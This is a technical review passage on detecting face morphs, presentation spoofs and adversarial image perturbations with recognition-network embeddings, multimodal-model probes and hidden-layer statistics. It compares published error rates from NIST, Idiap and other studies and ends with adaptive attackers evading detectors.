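Each dᵢ is a difference vector from the training set, with yᵢ = 1 for a morph and −1 for a bona fide pair. Training determines the constant b and the weights αᵢ, many of which are zero. γ controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. A new pair gets a high score if its difference vector lies near those of known morphs. Unlike a linear probe's decision boundary, this classifier's can be curved.

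Scherhag and colleagues decided against retraining the recognition network, partly because they had only about a thousand people's faces. They also wanted features that couldn't be specific to any morphing tool, and the existing network had learned its features from ordinary faces.

The study used four landmark-based tools to make morphs from each of two public photo collections, FERET (529 people) and FRGCv2 (533 people). The photos standing in for live captures varied in pose and expression or in lighting and sharpness. Each detector was trained on morphs made with one tool from one collection and tested on images from the other collection.

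With ArcFace's embeddings, the equal error rate was 0.6% to 3.2% on FERET and 3.2% to 7.1% on FRGCv2. Texture measurements, which did so well in Wandzik and colleagues' single-image test, were close to guessing on FRGCv2. On that collection, testing on morphs from a tool absent from training raised the error rate by less than one percentage point, far less than in the single-image tests. But all four tools made landmark morphs, so this was an easier test than training on landmark morphs and testing on morphs made by GANs or diffusion models.

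The choice of network mattered more. On FRGCv2, error rates were 10% to 17% with embeddings from a commercial network and 20% to 27% with embeddings from FaceNet.

ArcFace accepted as matches 77% of the morphs that the FaceFusion tool made from FRGCv2 photos. A classifier using differences between the same network's embeddings had equal error rates of 6% to 7% on those morphs. This is good evidence that internal features can reveal manipulation that a system's decision misses.

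Scherhag and colleagues also tested "demorphing", which uses only the recognition system's match score. It subtracts some of the live face from the passport photo and then runs an ordinary face comparison. If the photo is a morph, the remainder looks more like the accomplice and the match score drops. If the photo is genuine, the remainder still looks like the traveller. The method needs no training on morphs. On FRGCv2 its equal error rate was 3.4% to 8.6%, nearly as good as ArcFace's embeddings. On FERET it was clearly worse than the embeddings, at 4.1% to 7.7%. Demorphing used a different, commercial matcher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of internal access. It does suggest that part of the embedding detector's advantage over a plain match score comes from a better way of comparing the two images, rather than from internal access.

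Printing and scanning barely affected the embedding detector. Scherhag and colleagues printed the passport photos on a professional printer, scanned them at 300 dots per inch, and compressed them to 15 kilobytes to imitate photos stored on a passport chip. On FRGCv2, ArcFace's error rates stayed between 6.0% and 7.7% for every combination of processing applied to the training and test photos. The embeddings are insensitive to image quality, which is a handicap in single-image detection but helps here because the detector relies on evidence of a second identity.

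The detector was often confident when it was wrong. On FRGCv2, some genuine travellers scored close to 1, the highest morph score, and the paper's examples of these show strong facial expressions and headgear. On FERET, the errors were mostly missed morphs that closely resembled the live picture. Moving the threshold corrects few errors of either kind.

False alarms with near-maximum scores may explain why the detector did much worse at strict settings in NIST's test. Ngan and colleagues reported in July 2020 that a version trained on both collections and all four tools missed at most 16% of morphs on six datasets, at one false alarm per ten genuine pairs, and that no single-image detector did nearly as well. But at one false alarm per hundred, this version and every other differential detector in the test had very high miss rates. An equal error rate of a few percent had been a poor guide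 to performance at a setting that an airport could use.

Differential detectors have since improved at strict settings. In NIST's 2025 figures, the best ones detected 72% to 90% of morphs across open-source and closed-source morphing software. The leading algorithm Ngan described in 2026 is at the bottom of that range, with a 1% false alarm rate.

| Detector type (best cases, NIST 2025) | Morphs caught |
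|---|---|
| Single-image, familiar software | Up to 100% |
| Single-image, unfamiliar software | Can fall to well below 40% |
| Differential, across software | 72–90% |

Ngan and Grother explain this consistency by the same reasoning that led Scherhag and colleagues to predict it. Differential detectors usually build on face recognition technology and often compare identity information, which doesn't depend on the tool used to make the morph. NIST has also made its test stricter. The *FATE MORPH* results table, last updated in January 2026, lists each detector's miss rate at three false alarms per thousand genuine photos.

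### What a detector does to the whole gate

A border gate with a morph detector has two chances to stop an attacker and two chances to reject an honest traveller. Panzino, la Cava and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Integration of Morph Attack Detection in Automated Face Recognition Systems*, simulated a system in which the passport photo has to pass a morph detector before the matcher compares it with the traveller. The overall rate of false acceptances is

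GFMR = (1 − w) × FMR + w × IAPAR

FMR is the share of ordinary impostors that the system accepts, IAPAR is the share of morph attacks it accepts, and w is the assumed probability of a morph attack.

If a matcher accepts 0.1% of ordinary impostors and 90% of morphs, and morphs make up 1% of impostor attempts (w = 1%), it accepts about 1% of all impostor attempts, roughly ten times the rate without morphs. Suppose a second check detects 72% of morphs, and its misses are unrelated to the matcher's. About 25% of morphs then still get through, and the overall acceptance rate drops to about 0.35%. But if each check wrongly rejects 1% of honest travellers, the gate turns away about 2% of them.

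In practice, the components' misses may be related. Panzino and colleagues estimated the combined errors from each component's separate error curves, then checked the estimates against actual combinations. At realistic rejection rates, the estimated share of morphs accepted was too low by about 7 percentage points on average.

One study paired four single-image detectors with two matchers. On the FRLL-Morphs dataset, the best pair was FaceNet and a detector based on texture filters. When the detector was set to miss 1% of morphs, the whole system's equal error rate was 4.0%. Letting the detector miss 20% lowered the rate to 1.9%, because it then rejected fewer genuine photos.

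On AMSL, a set of cleaner-looking morphs, every pair had an error rate of about 50% at the strict setting. To catch almost every morph, the detectors had to reject nearly everyone. The best result on AMSL was 6.0%, again with the detector missing 20% of morphs.

These results are less impressive when compared with the baseline. FaceNet alone, with a suitable threshold, could apparently keep both kinds of error below 2% on FRLL-Morphs and below 4.5% on AMSL. So in those tests, adding a detector achieved nothing that a stricter matcher wouldn't have. But matching was unusually easy, because each person contributed one neutral and one smiling frontal photo, while a passport photo may be ten years old.

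The combination did better in a second experiment, where the detectors were trained on one morphing method and tested on others. FaceNet and the texture-filter detector together reached system error rates of 0.2% to 0.5%. Panzino and colleagues attribute this unexpected result to the two components catching different morphs. Crude blends preserve both identities and fool the matcher, but they leave marks that the detector picks up. GAN morphs look more realistic but resemble both faces less, so the matcher rejects more of them. Combining the best detector with the best matcher therefore doesn't necessarily give the best results.

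Ngan and Grother's guidance deals with the same trade-off. An airport that adds morph detection could loosen its matcher slightly to avoid rejecting too many travellers, but it would then accept a few more ordinary impostors. It could also skip the morph check for passports from countries where officials take the photo in person.

A passport office can sometimes use differential detection too, by comparing a renewal photo with the applicant's earlier ones. It can also search its whole database, where a morph may match two different people. Ngan and Grother still consider keeping morphs out of the system one of the most effective defences. If an official takes the picture, or a secure photo booth sends it directly to the passport office, the applicant has little opportunity to submit a morph.

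## Does reading features beat asking the model about the same face?

Asking a multimodal model whether a face is genuine is a tougher baseline than the match score. In August 2026, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland published a comparison of answers and features on the same images. It covered 16 multimodal models, 30 image encoders, four collections of spoofs and four of morphs.

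The best detectors with access to a model's internals made fewer errors than the best that used only its output. But the probes lost nearly all their advantage on spoofs when the images came from an unfamiliar dataset. In one family of models, a classifier on output probabilities beat the probe in every comparison.

### From a question to retrained weights

Three of the five methods in the study do not change the model's weights. In one, the researchers asked a model for a score between 0 and 1. In another, they trained a small network on the model's scores for 40 variants of "yes" and "no". In the third, they trained a linear probe on a frozen image encoder.

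The remaining methods involve fine-tuning. The researchers retrained the language half of InternVL3-8B on questions and answers about attacks, then asked it for a score as before. Separately, they retrained image encoders together with the linear classifier on top. In both cases they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small trainable correction to a large frozen weight matrix W:

W′ = W + (α/r)AB

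If W is d by k, then A is d by r and B is r by k. Training changes only A and B, and the constant α scales the correction they make to W. In InternViT-6B, each corrected matrix is 3,200 by 3,200 and has 10.24 million weights. With r = 8, A and B have 51,200 weights in total. Two corrections in each of 45 layers add about 4.6 million trainable weights, compared with 3,201 for a linear probe.

A program turned each of the datasets' labels into questions for the language half, such as whether an access gate should reject the image, which technique produced a morph, or which of two images was the attack. It produced 55,534 questions and answers about spoofs and 150,502 about morphs.

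The spoof datasets differ mainly in how they were recorded. MSU-MFSD contains printed photos and replays on a phone and a tablet. CASIA-FASD adds warped photos and photos with parts cut out, under varied lighting. Replay-Attack uses a fixed set-up, and OULU-NPU uses six different phones. The researchers trained most spoof detectors on each dataset in turn and tested them on all four. This gives four "source" results, on new images from the training dataset, and 12 "transfer" results, on other datasets. For morphs, they trained on two datasets, FFHQ and FRGC, and tested on four, which gives two source results and six transfer results.

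The table shows the lowest average error rate (ACER) for each method, in percent. Three quarters of the results in each average are transfer results.

| Method | Spoofs | Best model | Morphs | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a score | 32.9 | InternVL3-8B | 19.4 | InternVL3-8B |
| Classifier on output probabilities | 31.0 | InternVL3-8B | 8.0 | FaceLLM-8B |
| Linear probe on a frozen encoder | 24.4 | InternViT-6B | 5.0 | EVA-CLIP-8B |
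| Fine-tuned model that answers in words | 16.3 | InternVL3-8B, fine-tuned | 2.9 | InternVL3-8B, fine-tuned |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 14.9 | LLaVA-NeXT-7B's encoder | 3.7 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |

Simply asking the model is not a usable way to detect spoofs. InternVL3-8B had an error rate of 9.2% on CASIA-FASD but 47.3% on Replay-Attack, barely better than guessing. No model was best on all four datasets, so a model chosen for its results on one could do badly on another.

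Some of these failures seem to come from the language model. LLaVA-NeXT, a family of multimodal models, pairs image encoders with different language models. With Vicuna-7B, it scored exactly 50.0% on all eight datasets, as it would if it gave every face the same score. With Mistral-7B, it averaged 31.1% on spoofs and 31.9% on morphs. The Vicuna version apparently had the evidence available too, but its answers did not reflect it.

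### How much of the gain comes from access?

Probes are trained on labelled attacks and also have access to the model's internal representations. When the researchers asked models about the face, they used labelled images only to set the score threshold.

Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues also ran an earlier method by Ivanovska and Štruc, which uses a model's output probabilities without training a new classifier for each source dataset. Including this method helps separate the two advantages. The table below gives average error rates in percent.

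| Model | Spoofs: asking | Spoofs: probabilities, no new classifier | Spoofs: probabilities, trained classifier | Morphs: asking | Morphs: probabilities, no new classifier | Morphs: probabilities, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 32.9 | 35.9 | 31.0 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 11.0 |
| FaceLLM-8B | 39.8 | 36.1 | 31.3 | 34.4 | 17.1 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 40.8 | 35.9 | 37.4 | 41.9 | 18.9 | 16.4 |
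| Ovis1.5-Llama3-8B | 43.9 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 23.6 | 20.2 | 15.6 |

For morphs, using the probabilities instead of the written scores helped every model, even without training a classifier. Qwen2-VL-7B's error rate fell from 41.9% to 18.9%, and training a classifier lowered it by only another 2.5 points. So its probabilities contained a lot of information that its written scores left out. The wording of the question may explain part of the gain, because the trained classifier used a yes-or-no question instead of a request for a score.

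For spoofs, the benefit was smaller and less consistent. The trained classifier cut InternVL3-8B's error rate from 31.3% to 16.2% on source data but raised it from 33.4% to 36.0% in transfer. For two of the four models, the overall average was worse with a trained classifier than with the method that didn't use one.

The probes also had more chances to score well, because the researchers tried 30 encoders but only four models with a classifier on output probabilities. They picked the winners using the same test results they reported. The median probe was much worse than the winner, with average error rates of 34.6% on spoofs and 20.9% on morphs, which is slightly worse than asking InternVL3-8B. Only 11 of the 30 probes did better than asking that model on spoofs, and 11 did better on morphs.

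The best morph probe used EVA-CLIP-8B, an unusually large encoder with 8.2 billion weights, and reached 5.0%. The next best, on CLIP ViT-H/14, reached 12.1%. Classifiers on the output probabilities of FaceLLM-8B (8.0%) and InternVL3-8B (11.0%) each did better than 29 of the 30 probes, so any claim that internal features work better would rest on a single encoder.

### The same probe on another dataset

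Lorenz and colleagues published their benchmark of linear probes for detecting spoofs in July 2026, a month before the wider comparison. InternViT-6B had the lowest average error on its own datasets, at 1.6%, but it averaged 32.0% on the others.

| Training data | MSU-MFSD | CASIA-FASD | Replay-Attack | OULU-NPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSU-MFSD | 4.4 | 16.6 | 45.3 | 14.7 |
| CASIA-FASD | 28.1 | 1.8 | 21.3 | 25.9 |
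| Replay-Attack | 28.5 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 50.3 |
| OULU-NPU | 48.5 | 38.9 | 40.4 | 0.3 |

The probe trained on Replay-Attack was almost perfect on new images from that dataset but no better than chance on OULU-NPU. More training data from one source didn't solve the problem. OULU-NPU has 24,000 training images from six phones, yet the probe trained on it transferred worst. The probe trained on MSU-MFSD, which has less than a seventh as many training images, made far fewer errors on OULU-NPU than the OULU-NPU probe made on MSU-MFSD.

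Lorenz and colleagues plotted the embeddings in two dimensions and found that images still grouped strongly by dataset, even for InternViT-6B. That would explain the pattern, because a probe can separate prints from skin in one collection by using features that also reflect the camera, the lighting or the screen, and those features may mean something else in the next collection. However, such plots distort distances, so they are only suggestive.

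A detector can have an ACER near 50% even when its features still rank attacks below genuine faces. If a new camera shifts all the scores upwards, for example, the detector may accept everything at the old threshold. A phone maker could correct that by resetting the threshold with a modest set of labelled images from the new camera. Moving the threshold won't help if the features no longer rank attacks below genuine faces.

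A badly placed threshold cannot by itself explain an error rate well above 50%. As long as attacks tend to score lower than genuine faces across the whole range, no threshold can do worse than chance. The probe on the small ViT-MAE encoder, trained on CASIA-FASD, had an error rate of 64.8% on Replay-Attack, so it must have scored many attacks higher than genuine faces.

Asking a model has a built-in advantage in transfer tests because only the threshold is fitted to the source dataset. InternVL3-8B's error rate on spoofs was 31.3% when the researchers chose the threshold on the same dataset and 33.4% when they chose it on another. Thresholds from MSU-MFSD and OULU-NPU gave identical test results, probably because the model gave only a few distinct scores. Three of the 30 probes did better than asking in transfer, with error rates of 31.5%, 31.6% and 32.0%, and the other 27 did worse.

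On spoofs, the probes' large average advantage over asking the model comes mostly from familiar datasets. On source data, probing InternViT-6B was almost 30 points better than asking InternVL3-8B, but in transfer it was less than 2 points better.

Larger encoders did not reliably transfer better either. Among three CLIP encoders tested on spoofs, the transfer error rate rose with size, from 31.6% for ViT-B/32 to 34.0% for ViT-L/14 and 38.7% for ViT-H/14. On morphs it fell with size, from 20.5% to 17.5% and 15.9%. An encoder's pretraining could matter more than its size. The two ViT-MSN encoders, which learned to match partly hidden images to complete ones, had error rates of about 45% even on spoofs from familiar datasets.

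Morph probes transferred better on average, but very unevenly. After training on FFHQ, InternViT-6B had error rates of 0.0% on FRGC, 0.1% on FRLL and 31.1% on FERET. The FERET morphs were made with a different mix of tools and from different photos, so the result doesn't show which difference caused the higher error rate. Training on FRGC's uniform portraits transferred much worse, with error rates of 12.9% on FFHQ, 27.9% on FRLL and 38.7% on FERET.

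Separate classifiers had transfer problems too. Lorenz and colleagues found that the compact spoof detector DeepPixBiS had an error rate of 3.4% on source data and 43.1% in transfer. A probe on CLIP ViT-B/32 needs slightly less computation per image and had a transfer error rate of 31.6%. But Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues also tested FLIP-MCL, a version of CLIP fine-tuned for spoof detection using written descriptions. Its transfer error rate was 22.9%, and none of the 30 frozen encoders matched it. For morphs, the specialised detector SelfMAD had an average error rate of 11.3%, and only EVA-CLIP-8B's probe did better.

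### Asking and probing the same family

The best probes used features from InternViT-6B and EVA-CLIP-8B, neither of which is the encoder in InternVL3-8B, the model that did best when asked directly. Their scores therefore can't show whether a particular model's features contain evidence that its own answers lack. A few encoders in the study do come from models that the researchers also questioned. The table gives average error rates in percent, and the rates for asking use thresholds from the same dataset.

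| Model family | Task | Asking | Probe, source data | Probe, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Spoofs | 48.1 | 17.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Morphs | 49.7 | 3.5 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Spoofs | 39.0 | 16.2 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Morphs | 48.5 | 4.2 | 24.7 |
| InternVL3-8B and InternViT-300M | Spoofs | 31.3 | 23.9 | 47.7 |
| InternVL3-8B and InternViT-300M | Morphs | 19.4 | 5.5 | 35.9 |

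The Qwen models provide the cleanest evidence for reading features. Lorenz and colleagues extracted the encoders from released Qwen2.5-VL models, so the probed weights are very likely those that produced the answers. On morphs, both models performed close to chance when asked, while probes on their encoders separated morphs from genuine photos fairly well, even on unfamiliar datasets, so the features clearly held evidence that was missing from the answers. On spoofs, the probes' advantage on unfamiliar datasets was much smaller, and for the 3B model, asking worked better.

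For InternVL, by contrast, the probe was better than asking the model on source data but much worse in transfer, where it was close to chance on spoofs. The encoders being compared belong to the same family but may have different weights. Lorenz and colleagues used a standalone InternViT-300M from InternVL 2.5, whereas InternVL3-8B is a later release, and neither paper states that the weights are the same.

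InternVL also makes it possible to compare a probe with output probabilities:

| Method | Spoofs, source | Spoofs, transfer | Morphs, source | Morphs, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking InternVL3-8B | 31.3 | 33.4 | 23.3 | 18.0 |
| Its output probabilities, trained classifier | 16.2 | 36.0 | 1.9 | 14.1 |
| Probe on frozen InternViT-300M | 23.9 | 47.7 | 5.5 | 35.9 |
| Fine-tuned InternViT-300M | 4.6 | 42.6 | 0.0 | 26.1 |

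For morphs, the first two rows differ from the paper's summary. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues list 14.1% on source data and 21.1% in transfer for asking the model, but their FRGC row repeats the FFHQ row shifted by one column. Their averages for the trained classifier also include a result from the wrong column. Realigning the individual results gives the figures above and leaves the average for asking the model at 19.4%.

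The classifier on output probabilities beat the frozen probe in all four columns. Both were trained on labelled attacks, so a lack of training doesn't explain the probe's lower scores. Here, the encoder's summary vector was less useful for detecting attacks than the probabilities the language half produced after processing the patch vectors.

The study's probes read only the encoders' final features. They didn't read the hidden states of the language half, where the model combines the image with the question, or the encoders' earlier layers, although Wandzik and colleagues had found that earlier layers of face recognition networks were better for spotting morphs. The result therefore doesn't show that the outputs contained more evidence than the model's internals as a whole.

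### When both sides get training

After fine-tuning, the answering models and the best encoders seem tied on average, since each is ahead on one task. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues conclude that the choice between them should depend more on cost and purpose than on accuracy.

However, the two sets of averages cover different training data. The researchers trained the answering models only on OULU-NPU for spoofs and FFHQ for morphs, while each encoder's average also includes versions trained on other datasets. A fairer comparison includes only the detectors trained on OULU-NPU or FFHQ. The error rates below are percentages averaged over the four test datasets.

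| Method | Spoofs, trained on OULU-NPU | Morphs, trained on FFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| Best classifier on output probabilities | 31.2 | 8.6 |
| Best linear probe | 23.7 | 1.9 |
| Median linear probe | 36.8 | 21.6 |
| Fine-tuned model that answers in words | 17.7 | 2.9 |
| Best fine-tuned encoder | 9.1 | 0.5 |
| Median fine-tuned encoder | 30.1 | 2.2 |

When the training source was the same, the best encoders made far fewer errors than the answering models, but an operator would have to know in advance which encoder to choose. On spoofs, only four of the 30 fine-tuned encoders beat the answering model, and InternViT-300M, which is from the same family as the answering model's own encoder, had an error rate of 34.8%. The advantage of fine-tuned features was more general on morphs, where 19 of the 30 encoders beat the answering model.

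Even this comparison is imperfect because the answering models also learned from questions about attack types, image pairs and ordinary facial attributes, while the encoders had only a binary label for each image.

A good linear probe result doesn't identify the best encoder to fine-tune. On spoofs, InternViT-6B ranked first of 30 with frozen weights and 26th after fine-tuning. Its source error fell from 1.6% to 0.7%, while its transfer error rose from 32.0% to 39.8%. The additional weights seem to have fitted details of the training dataset more closely. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's encoder moved from 14th to first, with a transfer error rate of 19.8%. Across all 30 encoders, the rank correlation between linear probing and fine-tuning was 0.51 for spoofs and 0.33 for morphs.

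The encoders have a clearer advantage in speed. On an Nvidia H100 processor, InternVL3-8B's encoder took 1.95 milliseconds, while the complete model took 515.3. Fine-tuning took 46 minutes for the encoder and nine hours for the complete model. A phone or an automatic gate needs a fast decision, and a written explanation adds little. A passport examiner might want an explanation, and the fine-tuned answering models can write one, but the researchers didn't check whether those explanations were true.

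### Fakes outside the test collections

All four spoof datasets consist mainly of printed photos and replays. Moving from one to another changes the camera and the setting but seldom introduces a new kind of fake. Three-dimensional masks could be harder to detect, because several cues that work for flat fakes, including blur, blinking and depth, are inadequate for masks (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Knowledge-based Prompts for Robust 3D Mask Presentation Attack Detection*).

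Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, tested one cheap example, a stretchable nylon mask with a photo of a face printed on it. They bought 28 of these masks from an Etsy seller. They filmed 25 people wearing them over their faces or on the backs of their heads, and put masks on three mannequins. They used an iPhone 11 Pro to collect 51,218 attack images and 3,760 genuine ones from 100 people.

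The researchers then ran five existing spoof detectors without retraining them. Each detector had four versions, each trained on a different set of three public datasets. When people wore the masks over their faces, the average equal error rate ranged from 2.0% for the detector CF to 17.4% for GACD. When they wore the masks on the backs of their heads, GACD's average was 28.4%, with a standard deviation of 32.1 points across its four versions. The choice of training datasets could therefore matter at least as much as the unfamiliar mask. FLIP, which is built on CLIP, had error rates of 9.1% with masks over the face and 5.9% with masks on the back of the head.

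These results show that a detector can sometimes recognise a kind of fake that was absent from its training data. Manasa and colleagues think the fabric's blurring, stretching and loss of fine texture made the masks detectable, so a better mask might be harder to detect. None of the five detectors is a linear probe on a frozen encoder. The error rates also aren't comparable with the ACERs above, because an equal error rate uses the threshold that balances the two errors on the test images themselves. The researchers didn't measure how often the masks fool a face matcher.

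The Idiap comparison has further limits that affect both answers and features. It used single frames, even though the spoof datasets contain videos, so no detector could look for blinking or other movement. Its morphs were all digital, so it did not test the effects of printing and scanning, which had impaired several earlier detectors. Most of the morphing methods were also the same in the training and test data, unlike in Colbois and Marcel's held-out tests. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues measured every detector at a threshold meant to balance missed attacks and false alarms, so it is unclear how many attacks each would catch at a false-alarm rate low enough for an airport.

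Some of the test images may also have been in the models' pretraining data. FFHQ, FRGC, FERET, CASIA-FASD and Replay-Attack are all publicly distributed, and the researchers advise particular caution about the results from asking the model directly. But prior exposure can't fully explain a good score, because InternVL3-8B did well on CASIA-FASD and almost no better than chance on Replay-Attack, though both are public.

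## Do hidden layers reveal adversarial changes to an image?

Unlike a spoof or a morph, an adversarial example uses a small, optimised change to make a classifier fail at the task it was trained for. By 2017 researchers had published several detectors that looked for traces of such changes in a network's hidden layers. These and later detectors did well in their first tests, but most of those tests used attackers who did not try to evade the detector.

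### How faint changes add up

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photos of ten kinds of object. Each photo has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Suppose a simple classifier for pictures of that size computes a score z = w·x + b and labels the picture "gibbon" if z is above zero and "panda" otherwise. If someone changes each number xᵢ by δᵢ, the score changes by Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ.

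Let ε be the most that any one number may change. The score rises most when every number with a positive weight increases by ε and every number with a negative weight decreases by ε, which adds ε Σᵢ|wᵢ|. Suppose ε is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps, and every weight has a size of 0.05. For an image of 3,072 numbers, the score then rises by about 0.031 × 0.05 × 3,072 ≈ 4.8. If a panda photo starts with a score of −2, its score rises to 2.8, and the classifier's probability that it shows a gibbon rises from 12% to 94%.

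Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 0.09. This is why a classifier can handle ordinary camera noise but still fail on an adversarial change that is no larger.

For a deep network, which isn't a single weighted sum, someone who has the weights can calculate how strongly the score responds to each pixel value at a given image, use those responses in place of w to change the image slightly, and repeat. Researchers measure the total change either by the largest change to any one pixel value, as here, or by the straight-line distance between the original and changed images.

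### From the right class to the wrong one

An image classifier usually scores each class with a weighted sum of its final hidden features, then converts the scores into probabilities. A successful attack therefore has to change those features enough that a wrong class gets the highest score. The first layers receive an image that has barely changed, so their features can still resemble those of the original class.

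Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, passed an image and its altered version through the same network and measured how the difference between them changed from one layer to the next. At least one layer amplified the difference beyond its normal range in 87.5% of pairs altered by an attack, but in only 3.6% of pairs with ordinary alterations (cropping, flipping and random noise). On average, a single layer accounted for 70% of an attack's total amplification, so the switch from one class to another tends to be abrupt.

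A detector can compare an image's features with the average features of each class, since it doesn't have the original image. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) computed the cosine between an image's features and those averages at every layer of a small network. Ordinary images moved steadily closer to the average of their own class from layer to layer, while adversarial ones strayed. The threshold that best separated the two groups caught 80% of the adversarial images.

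### Distance from the nearest class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector that became a standard point of comparison. For each class c, they averaged the features of the training images to get a centre μ_c. They also computed one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all the classes, which describes how far features usually spread in each direction. The score for an image with features f(x) is

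M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. A very negative score means the image isn't typical of any class.

In an example with two features, the panda class is centred at (0, 0) and the gibbon class at (8, 0), and features spread with a standard deviation of 2 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second. One image has features (10, 0) and another has (8, 2), so each lies 2 units from the gibbon centre in ordinary distance. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 2²/2² = 1 for the first image and 2²/0.5² = 16 for the second. About 61% of genuine gibbon photos would have a larger Mahalanobis distance than the first image, but only about one in 3,000 would have a larger one than the second.

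The output probabilities hardly differ. Under the same assumptions, the log-odds of gibbon over panda are half the difference between the two squared distances. The first image's squared distances are 25 from panda and 1 from gibbon, which gives log-odds of 12. The second image's are 32 and 16, which gives 8. The classifier is more than 99.9% confident in both cases. The second image's unusual position adds 16 to its squared distance from each class, and this cancels when one distance is subtracted from the other. A confidence score can therefore miss an image that is far from everything the network has learned, as Lee and colleagues argue.

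They computed M at several depths of the network and combined the scores as Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x), with one weight α_ℓ for each depth ℓ. They fit the weights by logistic regression on ordinary and adversarial images, so the detector needed examples of attacks. Lower layers often gave better scores than the final features, including for one of the adversarial attacks.

### Counting neighbours

A few months earlier, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, had tried a different measurement. On a flat sheet covered evenly with points, doubling the radius around one point takes in four times as many neighbours, and in a solid block it takes in eight times as many. The growth rate gives the dimension of the space that the points fill. With rᵢ as the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour and k neighbours in all, the estimate is

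LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ/r_k) ]⁻¹

If four neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is about 1.7. If they lie at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, it is about 8.5, because the distances are closer together.

The features of ordinary images should lie near surfaces with relatively few dimensions. An attack can alter every pixel value and so push an image off its surface, where its neighbours come from several surfaces and the estimated number of dimensions rises. Ma and colleagues computed this estimate at every layer, drawing neighbours from a random batch of 100 ordinary images. A logistic regression then classified each image from its list of estimates, which had 26 numbers for their CIFAR-10 network. They counted images with random noise as ordinary, so the detector couldn't succeed by flagging noise.

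The AUROC against an optimisation attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner was 0.992 on handwritten digits (MNIST), 0.989 on CIFAR-10 and 0.976 on photos of house numbers, compared with 0.954, 0.938 and 0.907 for the best combination of two older measurements. A detector trained only on a simple one-step attack still scored 0.933 against the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10.

The layer-by-layer results complicate the case for looking inside the network. In the CIFAR-10 network, the fully connected layers separated adversarial images from ordinary ones, but the convolutional layers before them did not. The softmax layer, which holds the output probabilities, separated them most clearly. Anyone who could see the full list of probabilities and compare it with the lists for ordinary images would therefore have had the clearest evidence available from any single layer.

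Lee and colleagues then tested both detectors on the same CIFAR-10 images and a 34-layer network. The table gives AUROC values.

| Attack | Intrinsic dimensionality, trained on the same attack | Mahalanobis, trained on the same attack | Intrinsic dimensionality, trained on the one-step attack | Mahalanobis, trained on the one-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
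| Repeated small steps | 0.963 | 0.996 | 0.954 | 0.989 |
| DeepFool (seeks the smallest change) | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.719 | 0.781 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.822 | 0.958 | 0.775 | 0.939 |

The Mahalanobis detector was better throughout. The paper's introduction gives 95.8% as the share of Carlini–Wagner attacks the detector caught at a 5% false-alarm rate, but the results table lists that number as the AUROC. A detector with that AUROC can catch a much smaller share of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate.

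The intrinsic-dimensionality results also reversed between the two papers. In Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the detector had an AUROC of 0.824 on the one-step attack and 0.989 on the Carlini–Wagner attack. On Lee and colleagues' network, it had 0.997 on the one-step attack and 0.822 on Carlini–Wagner. The studies used different networks and attack settings, which evidently mattered as much as the choice of detector.

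### Running the classifier twice

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, used no hidden layers at all. The "features" in their title are pixel values. They simplified each image, for instance by reducing the number of colour levels or replacing each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood, and ran the classifier on both versions. If g(x) is the list of output probabilities, the score is

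score = Σ_c |g_c(x) − g_c(x_squeezed)|

The score ranges from 0 to 2. Suppose the classifier gives an altered panda photo probabilities of 0.01 for panda and 0.99 for gibbon, and gives the squeezed version 0.90 for panda and 0.10 for gibbon. The score is 0.89 + 0.89 = 1.78. An ordinary photo whose panda probability falls from 0.95 to 0.93 scores 0.04. The final detector used several kinds of squeezing and kept the largest score.

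| Dataset | Successful attacks caught | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.2% | 4.0% | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 4.9% | 0.957 |
| ImageNet (everyday photos) | 85.9% | 8.3% | 0.942 |

These totals cover ten attacks on MNIST, eleven on CIFAR-10 and nine on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught at least 98% of the Carlini–Wagner images but only 21% of the one-step images. Xu, Evans and Qi suspect that squeezing didn't remove the one-step attack's larger changes. But one-step images were the easiest for the Mahalanobis detector to catch, so the two approaches may catch different attacks.

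An output-level check can detect adversarial changes well by running the classifier again on a simplified version of the image. The second output can reveal how fragile the first answer was. The data-processing inequality implies that an output contains no more information about the image than the hidden state it was computed from, but this limit doesn't apply to the second output, which is computed from a different hidden state.

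### Attackers who know about the detector

Detectors can be tested against three increasingly strong attackers: one who doesn't know that a detector exists, one who knows what kind of detector the system uses, and one who also has its trained parameters. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers and found that attackers could evade all ten by designing inputs against each one, usually with little or no extra visible change.

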